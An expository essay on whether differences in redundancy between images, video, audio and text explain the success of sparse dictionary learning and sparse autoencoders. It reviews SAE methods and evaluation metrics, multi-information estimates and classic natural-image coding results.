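# Does a Modality's Redundancy Decide Whether Sparse Dictionary Learning Succeeds?

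## What does sparse dictionary learning do, and what counts as success?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each data point as a weighted sum of a few directions, picked from a large set called the dictionary, which the method learns from the data. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran such a method on small patches of photographs and obtained edge detectors much like those of cells in the visual cortex. Today researchers mostly apply it to neural networks. They record activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes for each token (such as a piece of a word or an image patch), and look for directions that stand for something a person can name.

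Sparse dictionary learning appears to work better on some kinds of data, or modalities, than on others. One explanation is that images, video, audio and text differ in redundancy, meaning how well one part of the data predicts another. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), a paper on training image models to fill in hidden patches, gives the usual intuition that a model can often restore a missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene, while a missing word carries more meaning. Whether this difference explains where dictionary learning succeeds or fails is a separate question, and testing it requires some technical tools.

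### A few directions out of many

Write x for a data point, D for a matrix whose columns are the directions, and z for the list of their strengths. The model is

x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Usually the dictionary is overcomplete: it has more directions than x has dimensions. Infinitely many choices of z then rebuild x exactly, and sparsity is what picks among them. Training searches for the D and z that make the following as small as possible on average over the data:

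‖x − Dz‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. The most direct penalty is L0, the number of non-zero entries in z. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this count stays flat under small changes, which gives training no slope to follow. The common substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z.

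A two-dimensional example shows how the penalties work. Take three directions of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The point (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. The second code has the lower penalty on both measures, with an L0 of 1 against 2 and an L1 of 5 against 7. The point (1.6, 0.8) lies along none of the three directions, but it equals both d₁ + d₃ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. These two codes have the same L0, but the first has the lower L1 (2 against 2.4). Using 1.6d₁ alone leaves a squared error of 0.64, a fifth of the point's squared length. If the penalty is λ for each active direction, adding a second direction reduces the sum of squared error and penalty only when λ is below 0.64.

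The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small, an error known as shrinkage. When we rebuild (3, 4) from d₃ alone with strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength is 4.5 instead of 5, although the direction is still right.

### The sparse autoencoder

Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem for every data point, which Barez and colleagues note does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with one learned layer:

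z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  (the encoder)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec  (the decoder)

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A learned feature is one of these columns together with its strength on each input. The encoder takes little compute but is crude, since it replaces a solver's many steps with a single linear map and a cut-off. Some researchers consider this an advantage because a network's own layers are about as simple, so the network might not be able to use a code that only a solver could recover. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the proponents of this argument did not test it.

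SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original method sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty. It also fixes the length of each dictionary direction at one, because otherwise training could halve every value and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. On the small language model GPT-2, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, BatchTopK uses one global threshold instead,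 so that the code for an input does not depend on the other inputs in its batch.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. Training penalises L0 directly, using an approximate slope near each threshold because L0 has no useful slope of its own.

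| Method | What the researcher sets | L0 on a single input | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ | floats | an outcome of training |
| TopK | k | k | k |
| BatchTopK | k | floats | k in training, roughly k in use |
| JumpReLU | λ | floats | an outcome of training |

If we train TopK SAEs with k = 64 on an image model and a text model, L0 is the same for both, so any difference between the modalities has to appear in the reconstruction error. With L1 or JumpReLU SAEs, both L0 and reconstruction error can differ. Using the same λ doesn't make the comparison fair, because its effect depends on how the activations are scaled, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) note for their own setting in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The problem also arises within a single language model. Bussmann and colleagues object that earlier tests of JumpReLU compared SAEs with clearly different L0. A claim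 that images need more active features than text is therefore meaningful only at matched reconstruction quality, and preferably over a range of settings.

All these mechanisms also ignore the order of the data. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that TopK and BatchTopK implicitly treat the codes of different inputs as independent draws. Shuffling a network's activations for a whole film would therefore leave the best dictionary unchanged. The objective doesn't directly account for redundancy between tokens, so that redundancy can matter only through what each x contains.

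### Raw data and activations

In the classical work, x is raw data, such as a patch of pixels or a short segment of a sound wave, so its redundancy is that of the modality itself. When x is a network's activation, its contents also depend on how the network's layers mixed information between tokens and on what training led those layers to keep.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, report a sign of this in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In deeper layers, fewer SAE features are active on the image patches and more are active on a special token that summarises the whole picture. The researchers interpret this as information moving from the patches to the summary token. Two patches of blue sky have nearly identical pixels, but how similar their representations are ten layers later depends on CLIP as well as on the sky. Edge detectors learned from pixels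 are therefore weak evidence about SAEs on image models, and an SAE's disappointing results on an image model do not show that the method is poorly suited to images themselves.

### Clean and complete

From here on, success means that a decomposition is clean and complete. It is clean if each learned feature stands for one thing and fires whenever that thing is present. It is complete if the dictionary includes all the true features, which are the directions that generated the data, including the rare ones. The closest published standard, from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), requires units to be unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that they do not break down into smaller units.

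Sparsity can work against cleanness. Suppose d₁ stands for "blue", d₂ stands for "square", and the point (3, 4) came from a blue square. The true code is 3d₁ + 4d₂, but both penalties are lower for the wrong code, 5d₃. Leask and colleagues give a larger example with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Using nine features, one for each combination, is sparser because only one is active at a time, but colour and shape are no longer represented separately. A feature can also fail to be clean by staying off when it should be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites the case of a feature for words beginning with L that may stay off at "lion" because a separate lion feature covers it.

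Completeness is harder to check. Leask and colleagues added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same GPT-2 activations. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. This test can show that a dictionary is incomplete but can't show that it is complete, because an even larger dictionary might have features that it lacks.

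Researchers who generate the data themselves can measure recovery, the share of true features that some learned feature matches closely. They can't do this for a real network, because its true features are unknown. Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, say they lack a gold-standard measure of quality. Papers report substitute measures instead.

Explained variance is the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures. Some papers instead report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Explained variance can be high even when every direction is wrong. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input, which reconstructs everything but has no structure. In the plane, this amounts to placing a direction at every angle. Squared error also weights a direction by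 its variance, which may not match its effect on what the network does. Researchers therefore often put x̂ back into the network in place of x and measure how much worse its predictions get. How large the loss appears depends heavily on the scale used. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4 on a scale where deleting the activation counts as zero, yet the network's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

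L0 measures the length of the description. Training pushes L0 down, so a low value is poor evidence that the description is right. Merging blue with square lowers L0 further.

Dead features, which never fire over a long sample (10 million tokens in both Gao's and Templeton's work), are wasted capacity. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, each with fewer than 300 features active per token and at least 65% of variance explained. The share of dead features rose from 2% in the SAE with one million features to 65% in the one with 34 million. Better training can lower this share. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE with them. A high dead share on video or audio may therefore be due more to untuned training than to the modality.

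Seed stability is the share of learned features that reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose match the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise their average similarity. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner whether matched by encoder or by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. In an SAE with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Low stability means that the data and the objective do not determine a single dictionary, but the unshared features can still be meaningful, and many were easy to interpret. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features concentrate in regions of activation space that recur between runs, so different runs may be describing the same regions with different features. High stability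 does not guarantee good features either, because a merged feature can reappear in every run.

Stability also depends on L0. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports stability of about 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and nearly zero for k = 256, after a billion training tokens. An image SAE might therefore look less stable than a text SAE only because it runs with more active features.

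People or, more often, language models assign interpretability scores. Templeton and colleagues had a model rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fits the text on which the feature fires. This tests only half of cleanness, because the rater doesn't see text where the feature fails to fire. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, in which the description has to distinguish 100 passages where the feature fires from 100 where it does not. A description that is too broad can still get a high score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an older method gave the description "stop" a high score. Because scoring starts from the learned features, it also can't detect true features that are missing from the dictionary.

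### Two forms of the hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that a modality's redundancy alone determines how clean and complete the learned dictionary is. Once we know how redundant the data are, knowing whether they are images or text should not help us predict the result. Two modalities with equal redundancy should therefore do equally well under the same recipe. Ranking the four modalities by redundancy should also rank them by success, but a match would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in 24, or one in 12 if a reversed ranking also counts. Much stronger evidence would come from an experiment that changes one dataset's redundancy, keeps its true features and their frequencies fixed, and tests whether recovery of those features changes too.

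The weak form makes redundancy one influence among several. It predicts that an intervention on redundancy changes the results somewhat, and that changing the network, the token size or the SAE recipe also changes them, even on the same data. If the intervention had no effect, that would be evidence against both forms. Joseph and colleagues in effect leave the weak form open when they ask why their image SAEs have so many active features. Their four candidate explanations are "information density", patch size, the difference between patches and summary tokens, and training methods borrowed from language.

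A defender of the strong form could argue that success depends on the redundancy of the network's activations, not of the pixels. This is reasonable, but it is no longer a claim about modalities, because the network's design and training partly determine how redundant its activations are.

The direction of the effect is also unsettled. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* calls language information-dense and images redundant, whereas Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may be denser than language. Both could be right, because they may be measuring different units. A photograph is highly predictable pixel by pixel, but one patch in Joseph and colleagues' CLIP model covers 32 by 32 pixels and may well hold more information than a word, even after the predictable part is removed. Until someone fixes the unit and measures the dependence between units in bits, using a quantity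 called multi-information, "more redundant" can support either prediction.

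## How redundant are images, video, audio and text?

Multi-information is the number of bits we save by storing the parts of a signal together instead of separately. The entropy H of a part is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for it. The multi-information of n parts is the sum of their entropies minus their joint entropy:

I(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

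Multi-information is zero if the parts are independent and positive otherwise. We can calculate it by taking the parts in order and adding up the bits we save on each one by knowing all the earlier ones. It therefore measures how predictable the parts are, and we can estimate it using a good predictor, human or machine.

Suppose the brightness values of two neighbouring pixels follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. Then

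I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Two pixels with a correlation of ρ = 0.95 share about 1.68 bits. Knowing one pixel leaves only 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the other's variance. The range of likely values shrinks to 31% of its former width, and each halving of the width corresponds to one shared bit. Pixels with a correlation of 0.5 share only 0.21 bits, and those with a correlation of 0.99 share 2.83.

Second-order redundancy is the dependence that correlations capture and whitening removes. Gaussian data has only this kind, but other data can also have higher-order redundancy, which whitening leaves in place. For example, two numbers might have the same size, either 1 or 3 with equal probability, but get their signs from separate coin tosses. Each number has four equally likely values, so it takes 2 bits to encode. The pair takes only 3 bits, one for the size and two for the signs, so the numbers share 1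 bit even though their correlation is zero.

### Inside a token or between tokens

Grouping the parts of a signal into tokens splits its redundancy in two:

total multi-information = sum of the multi-information inside each token + multi-information between the tokens

Token size changes how much of the redundancy lies within tokens and how much lies between them, but not the total. In a long row of pixels where each pixel depends directly only on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.95, every adjacent pair adds 1.68 bits of redundancy. If a token is one pixel, all of this redundancy lies between tokens. If a token is 16 pixels, 15 of every 16 adjacent pairs fall inside a token, so only a sixteenth of the redundancy lies between tokens. Sparse dictionary learning treats each token separately, so on raw data it can use only the redundancy within tokens.

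### Images

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which sets the wave's position. The amplitudes determine all the second-order correlations, while the phases carry the higher-order structure (Loxley, 2013, *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*). In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the number of cycles per unit of distance. A wave's variance is proportional to its amplitude squared, so it falls roughly as 1/f². The number of waves between f and 2f grows as f², so every doubling of frequency contributes about the same variance. A few coarse waves therefore account for about as much variance as many fine ones, which makes nearby pixels similar. The correlation between neighbouring pixels is typically above 0.9, though it depends on sharpness and resolution.

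A pixel has many neighbours, so it shares more information with them than the 1.68 bits in the two-pixel example. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, took patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs of natural scenes around Bristol and applied a linear transformation that removes all pairwise correlations. This reduced the multi-information by 3.13 bits per pixel in greyscale and 4.07 bits per colour value. Filters that also target higher-order structure removed only 2 to 3% more. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, used a different method and found that correlations among three pixels add only about 4% to the redundancy.

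Neither result gives the total redundancy. Hosseini, Sinz and Bethge (2010), in *Lower bounds on the redundancy of natural images*, point out that multi-information is intrinsically hard to estimate. Both methods they compare, one using increasingly large patches and the other predicting a pixel from increasingly large neighbourhoods, give lower bounds. Linear filters and groups of three pixels can miss dependence that involves whole contours or objects. Ruderman (1994) compares the distribution of natural images to beer foam, a thin mesh of fluid in mostly empty space, and doubts that any simple transformation would remove the distribution's complexity.

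Second-order redundancy in images is very local. Eichhorn and colleagues found that patches of 7 by 7 pixels gave about 90% of the redundancy reduction that very large patches would give. Image models usually use patches of 14 by 14 pixels or more, so most of this redundancy is within individual tokens.

### Video

Video adds redundancy between frames, and the amount depends on the frame rate and on what happens in the scene. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are usually almost identical, but frames a second apart may not be. Comparing pixels at the same position can understate the redundancy. When a camera pans across a brick wall, nearly every pixel changes, but the new frame is mostly the old one moved sideways.

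Video codecs, the programs that compress video, exploit this. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026), which presents a vision model built around the same idea, describes the scheme. The codec stores an occasional frame in full. For the frames that follow, it divides the picture into blocks of 4 by 4 to 64 by 64 pixels and records how far each block has moved. It then stores a residual, the part of the new frame that the movement doesn't explain. Residuals are small in a static shot and large when something new appears. *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* (2026) scores how new each frame is using residuals and the share of blocks that the codec could not encode in fewer bits by predicting them from other frames. At a cut to a new scene, the codec predicts no block from earlier frames and the residual is the largest in the video.

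Multi-information cannot be calculated from the size of an ordinary video file, because codecs shrink files both by removing redundancy and by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice.

### Audio

In audio, the correlation between neighbouring samples depends heavily on the sampling rate. For a narrow band of noise around frequency f, recorded at s samples per second, the correlation is cos(2πf/s). For a band around 200 Hz, this is 0.997 at 16,000 samples per second, or 3.7 bits under the Gaussian formula. The same sound recorded at 48,000 samples per second has a correlation of 0.9997, or 5.3 bits. For a band around 4,000 Hz recorded at 16,000 samples per second, neighbouring samples have zero correlation, but samples two steps apart are almost exact opposites. Prediction therefore requires several past samples. FLAC, the standard format for lossless audio compression, predicts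 each sample from a linear combination of earlier ones.

Audio models typically use frames a few hundredths of a second long as tokens. Each frame contains hundreds of samples, so the redundancy between neighbouring samples falls within a single token. Neighbouring frames still share features that change more slowly, such as the speaker's voice and the sound of the room.

The redundancy of audio depends heavily on the recording format. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) trained one model to compress commercial music at several bit depths (the number of bits stored per sample). The model shrank the same music by a factor of about 1.5 at 24 bits, 1.8 at 16 bits and 3.4 at 8 bits, so the redundancy, measured as the share of the file removed, was about 33%, 44% and 71%. The researchers suggest that many of the lowest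 bits at 24-bit depth are inaudible noise. Noise bits that are independent of everything else raise the sum of the separate entropies and the joint entropy by the same amount, so they leave the multi-information unchanged but make it a smaller share of the file. Petrov and Zhaoping found a similar effect in images, where the information that pixels share stops growing at about 6 bits per pixel.

Redundancy can also differ greatly within audio. Long and colleagues trained models separately on each dataset, and at 8 bits these models compressed recordings of spoken digits by a factor of 2.1 and Beethoven piano sonatas by a factor of 7.9.

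### Text

In the classic measurement for text, Shannon (1951, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*) had a subject read a stretch of English and guess the next character, out of 26 letters and the space, until the guess was right. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. An identical twin who made the same guesses could rebuild the text from the number of guesses each character took, so these counts contain the same information as the text. From their frequencies, Shannon calculated that a character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Encoding a character without any knowledge of English takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, so English is 73 to 87% redundant.

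Some of that reduction comes from certain characters, such as spaces and E's, being more common than others. This alone lowers the entropy to 4.03 bits per character. Multi-information counts only the further reduction from dependence between characters, which is 2.7 to 3.4 bits per character. The greyscale photographs gave at least 3.13 bits per pixel, so text and images look about equally redundant when measured per character and per pixel.

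Shannon's figures also let us divide the redundancy of text into the part within words and the part between them. Word frequencies alone give about 11.8 bits per word, or 2.14 bits per character with the space included. The way letters form words therefore saves about 1.9 bits per character, and earlier words save another 0.8 to 1.5. For a whole word, the preceding text supplies roughly 4.7 to 8.5 of the 11.8 bits, or 40 to 72%. A missing word is harder to restore than a missing letter, but context still provides much of the information needed.

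Later work barely changed the estimate at this range. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite an upper bound of 1.25 bits that Cover and King obtained in 1978 by having people bet on the next letter. Shannon thought that predictability levelled off at around 100 letters, but Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models instead of human guessers and found that web text keeps getting more predictable out to about 10,000 characters. Poetry was less predictable and seemed to level off. They also counted pairs of characters without a model. Most of the information that two characters share is gone once they are 5 to 10 characters apart, but a small amount remains even when they are thousands apart.

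Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much information a stretch of text gives a language model about the equally long stretch after it. In books and scientific papers, this grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 whenever both stretches doubled in length, with no sign of levelling off. In the idealised row of pixels, by contrast, the left and right halves share 1.68 bits however long the row is, because only the two pixels at the boundary connect them. Real images have longer-range structure than that row, but the 7-by-7 result is consistent with the same contrast. Dependence in text is less local than in pixels, so much of it remains between tokens. Order matters too, since the shared information grew more slowly when Lufkin and colleagues shuffled the more distant text in chunks of 24 tokens, keeping every word. Computer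 code and formal proofs followed a different curve.

### Putting the modalities on one scale

Compressed size is the most direct way to compare redundancy across modalities, because a compressor can process any file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte chunks. The language model Llama 2 7B compressed the text to 8.9% of its original size, the speech to 23.1% and the images to 53.4%. By this measure, text is the most redundant of the three and images are the least.

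Llama 2 was trained mostly on text, however, which favours that result. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor with no prior training, ranked the modalities differently on the same chunks, compressing speech to 38.2% of its original size, text to 50.0% and images to 62.4%. When it compressed each gigabyte as a whole, text fell to 23.0%, below speech at 29.9%, while images improved only to 57.9%. Text gained most from the longer context, as we would expect if it has long-range dependence. Part of the gain, though, arose because LZMA2 no longer had to relearn the statistics of English in every short chunk.

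Bit depth also affects how much the audio compresses. Long and colleagues note that the speech in this comparison had only 8 bits per sample. FLAC compressed it to 30.3% of its original size, but compressed 16-bit recordings from the same collection, LibriSpeech, only to 57%. The best model that Long and colleagues trained on the 16-bit version compressed it to 47%, which is close to the figures for images.

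Models trained to fill in hidden parts of their data suggest another ranking, since more redundant data should remain predictable when more of it is hidden. The text model BERT (2018) hid 15% of its tokens. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* hid 75% of image patches. In 2022, VideoMAE hid 90% of video patches and Audio-MAE hid 80% of the patches of a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time. This ranking makes text the least redundant modality, whereas the previous one made it the most redundant. But the percentages are settings that produced useful models, not measurements of dependence, and the tasks differ in difficulty. An image model can reduce its squared error with a blurry guess, whereas BERT had to pick the right token out of tens of thousands.

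More recent work removes tokens from finished models to save computation. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Mixture-of-Depth for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, took a model that answers questions about images and video and trained it to let most visual tokens skip most layers. The model kept 99.6% of its performance on images and 97.8% on video when it processed 25% of the tokens. It kept 95.6% on images with 5% of the tokens, and 96.8% on video with 10%. *OneVision-Encoder* processes between 3.1% and 25% of the patches in a video and outperforms a standard vision model by an average of 4.1% on video tasks, although the two also differ in how they were trained.

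Such results put an upper limit on how many tokens a task needs, but a token can be unnecessary without being redundant. To answer a question about the colour of a car, the model can ignore a street sign even if nothing else in the picture predicts it. The slightly better figures for images at 25% are weak evidence that images are more redundant than video, because the image and video questions differ.

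The strong form of the hypothesis therefore has no single ranking of modalities to work with.

| Modality | Measure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Multi-information removed by decorrelation, greyscale | 3.13 bits per pixel | Eichhorn and colleagues |
| Images | Compressed size, Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | 53.4% | Delétang and colleagues |
| Images | Patches hidden in training | 75% | *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* |
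| Images | Performance kept with 25% of tokens | 99.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Video | Patches processed | 3.1 to 25% | *OneVision-Encoder* |
| Video | Patches hidden in training | 90% | VideoMAE |
| Video | Performance kept with 25% of tokens | 97.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Audio | Compressed size of speech, Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | 23.1% | Delétang and colleagues |
| Audio | Compressed size of speech, trained audio model, 16-bit | 47% | Long and colleagues |
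| Audio | Spectrogram patches hidden in training | 80% | Audio-MAE |
| Text | Entropy with 100 characters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character (73 to 87% redundant) | Shannon |
| Text | Compressed size, Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | Delétang and colleagues |
| Text | Tokens hidden in training | 15% | BERT |
| Text | Growth in shared information when both stretches double | 1.5 to 1.6 times | Lufkin and colleagues |

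## Which part of an image's redundancy does sparse coding use?

Researchers connected redundancy with edge detectors decades before anyone learned a dictionary from photographs. Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode highly redundant input into signals with little redundancy. Edge detectors fit this proposal because one signal can represent the many pixels that change together at an edge. Barlow called an edge a "suspicious coincidence" because its pixels change together far more often than they would by chance.

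Forty years later, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, judged that the proposal had overemphasised compression. The two human optic nerves together contain about 2 million fibres, but the primary visual cortex (V1), which contains the edge-detecting cells, has about a billion neurons, so the cortex has little need to save space. Compact codes also make it hard for an animal to learn how often things occur, which it has to do. Counting is easiest if some cell fires for one thing and little else, whereas in a compact code every cell takes part in many messages. Barlow concluded that the brain needs to recognise redundancy and make it explicit rather than remove it. Eichhorn and colleagues trace the newer phrase "redundancy exploitation" to Barlow (2002), in *The exploitation of regularities in the environment by the brain*.

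A sparse code can make redundancy explicit by converting the dependence between pixels into unequal on and off frequencies for each unit. Suppose a unit is on for 2% of inputs and off for the rest. It carries an average of 0.14 bits per input, while an on-off unit could carry 1 bit, so most of its capacity is unused. If all the units are independent, their multi-information is zero, and the probability of any combination of units is the product of their separate probabilities.

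### From photographs to edges

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether sparsity was enough to produce edge detectors. They learned a dictionary of 192 functions from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest.

Before training, they multiplied the amplitude of every wave in the photographs by

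R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The factor f cancels the 1/f fall in amplitude and so whitens the image. Without it, a wave at 10 cycles per picture has 64 times the variance of one at 80 cycles, and squared error gives it 64 times the weight. A dictionary trained on unwhitened images would mostly describe blurry gradients. The exponential factor suppresses the finest detail, where the square pixel grid introduces artefacts.

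The training objective was the one given earlier for sparse dictionary learning. For the sparsity cost of a coefficient x, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and all three gave qualitatively similar results. The algorithm alternated between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, it searched for the coefficients that minimised the total cost for each patch.
2. After every 100 patches, it changed each function in proportion to the average of its coefficient times the remaining error. Active functions therefore moved towards whatever the reconstruction had missed.

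It also rescaled the functions to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the functions to compensate. L1 sparse autoencoders prevent the same problem by fixing the length of each direction. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

Most of the learned functions were localised (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented (elongated in one direction) and band-pass (limited to a narrow range of spatial frequencies). Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their average length was 1.3 times their width. For V1's simple cells, which respond to edges and bars, the figures are roughly 1.5 octaves and 2 times. Learning lowered the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 bits with the random initial functions to 4.0 bits, with a squared error of 10% of the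 image variance.

Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images, which they made by adding up a few pixels, a few gratings or a few overlapping Gabor functions (small striped patches that fade out at the edges). The algorithm recovered the components in all three cases.

### Why correlations do not reveal edges

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible, and their coefficients are uncorrelated. When applied to patches of photographs, it gives waves that extend across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field describe a control that keeps the amplitudes of the waves in natural images but randomises their phases, which produces cloudy noise without edges. PCA gives components that look the same for this noise and for the photographs.

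The reason is that PCA uses only pairwise correlations, which ignore phase. A sharp edge depends on phase because it forms where waves of many frequencies line up. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, illustrate this with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint distribution of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new picture with similar pairwise statistics. The new picture contained no lines, even though these distributions contain more information than the correlations. When they instead matched the joint distribution of the nine pixels in each 3 by 3 block, the lines returned.

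Whitening leaves one thing undecided, which is how to rotate the data. A small example shows why this matters. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each equal to 0 with probability 0.9 and to +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Like s₁ and s₂, u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so we cannot identify the original pair from correlations, but we can from entropies. Each of s₁ and s₂ has an entropy of 0.57 bits, for a total of 1.14. Each of u and v has an entropy of 0.91 bits, for a total of 1.82, but their joint entropy is still 1.14 bits because the rotation loses no information. So u and v share 0.68 bits. They are also less sparse, since each is zero 81.5% of the time instead of 90%. In this example, the sparsest rotation is also the most independent one. If s₁ and s₂ were Gaussian, we could not identify the original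 pair this way, because every rotation would have the same distribution.

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the rotation, or more generally the linear transformation, that makes the outputs as independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, applied it to 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches and trained 144 filters. A rotation in 144 dimensions has 10,296 free angles, and the correlations don't determine any of them.

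Different ways of choosing the angles give very different filters. PCA's filters are waves spread over the whole patch. Symmetric whitening, which changes the image as little as possible, gives small centre-surround spots, each whitening a single pixel. ICA's filters lie between these extremes. Most were localised and oriented like those of Olshausen and Field, and their outputs were sparser than those of PCA or symmetric whitening. Bell and Sejnowski caution that a dataset may have no fully independent solution, and that the algorithm may fail to find one that exists.

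Both methods therefore learn edges from higher-order redundancy. In Olshausen and Field's experiment, the filter removed most of the second-order redundancy before learning began.

### How many bits the edges save

If edge filters exist to reduce redundancy, they should remove noticeably more of it than other whitening filters do. Total multi-information is hard to estimate, but it is much easier to estimate how much it differs between two linear transformations. If both preserve volume, they leave the joint entropy unchanged, so the difference in multi-information equals the difference between the summed entropies of the individual filter outputs.

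Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, compared ICA with PCA, symmetric whitening, random whitening and predictive coding, which encodes the difference between each pixel and its predicted value. For patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels, all the decorrelating methods came within 5% of one another. ICA's extra gain was always under 2%.

Eichhorn and colleagues repeated the comparison on the photographs for which earlier researchers had reported ICA's largest advantage. They tuned their ICA algorithm to the same entropy estimator that they used for scoring, which should favour ICA. The baseline was random decorrelation, which whitens the data and then rotates it at random. Its filters have no recognisable shape, yet it accounts for the reductions already mentioned, 3.13 bits per pixel in greyscale and 4.07 per colour value. The table shows how much each of the other methods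 added to these reductions, in bits per pixel or colour value.

| Method | Extra multi-information removed, greyscale | Extra multi-information removed, colour | Improvement in log-loss, greyscale | Improvement in log-loss, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.040 | 0.088 |
| PCA | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.075 |
| ICA | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.088 | 0.164 |
| Spherical model | not applicable | not applicable | 0.287 | 0.276 |

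ICA's extra gain is 2.4% of the total reduction for greyscale images and 3.2% for colour images. Its advantage over PCA is even smaller, at 0.04 bits for greyscale and 0.07 bits for colour. Larger patches did not increase the advantage.

Eichhorn and colleagues compared ICA, which assumes that the filter outputs are independent, with a spherical model, which assumes that every direction in the whitened data is equally likely and describes only how far a patch lies from the centre. They measured how well each model fits new data by its log-loss, the average number of bits needed to encode each value at a fixed precision. The spherical model improved the log-loss by more than three times as much as ICA in greyscale and 1.7 times as much in colour, although it has only two adjustable parameters and ICA has more than 10,000 for colour patches.

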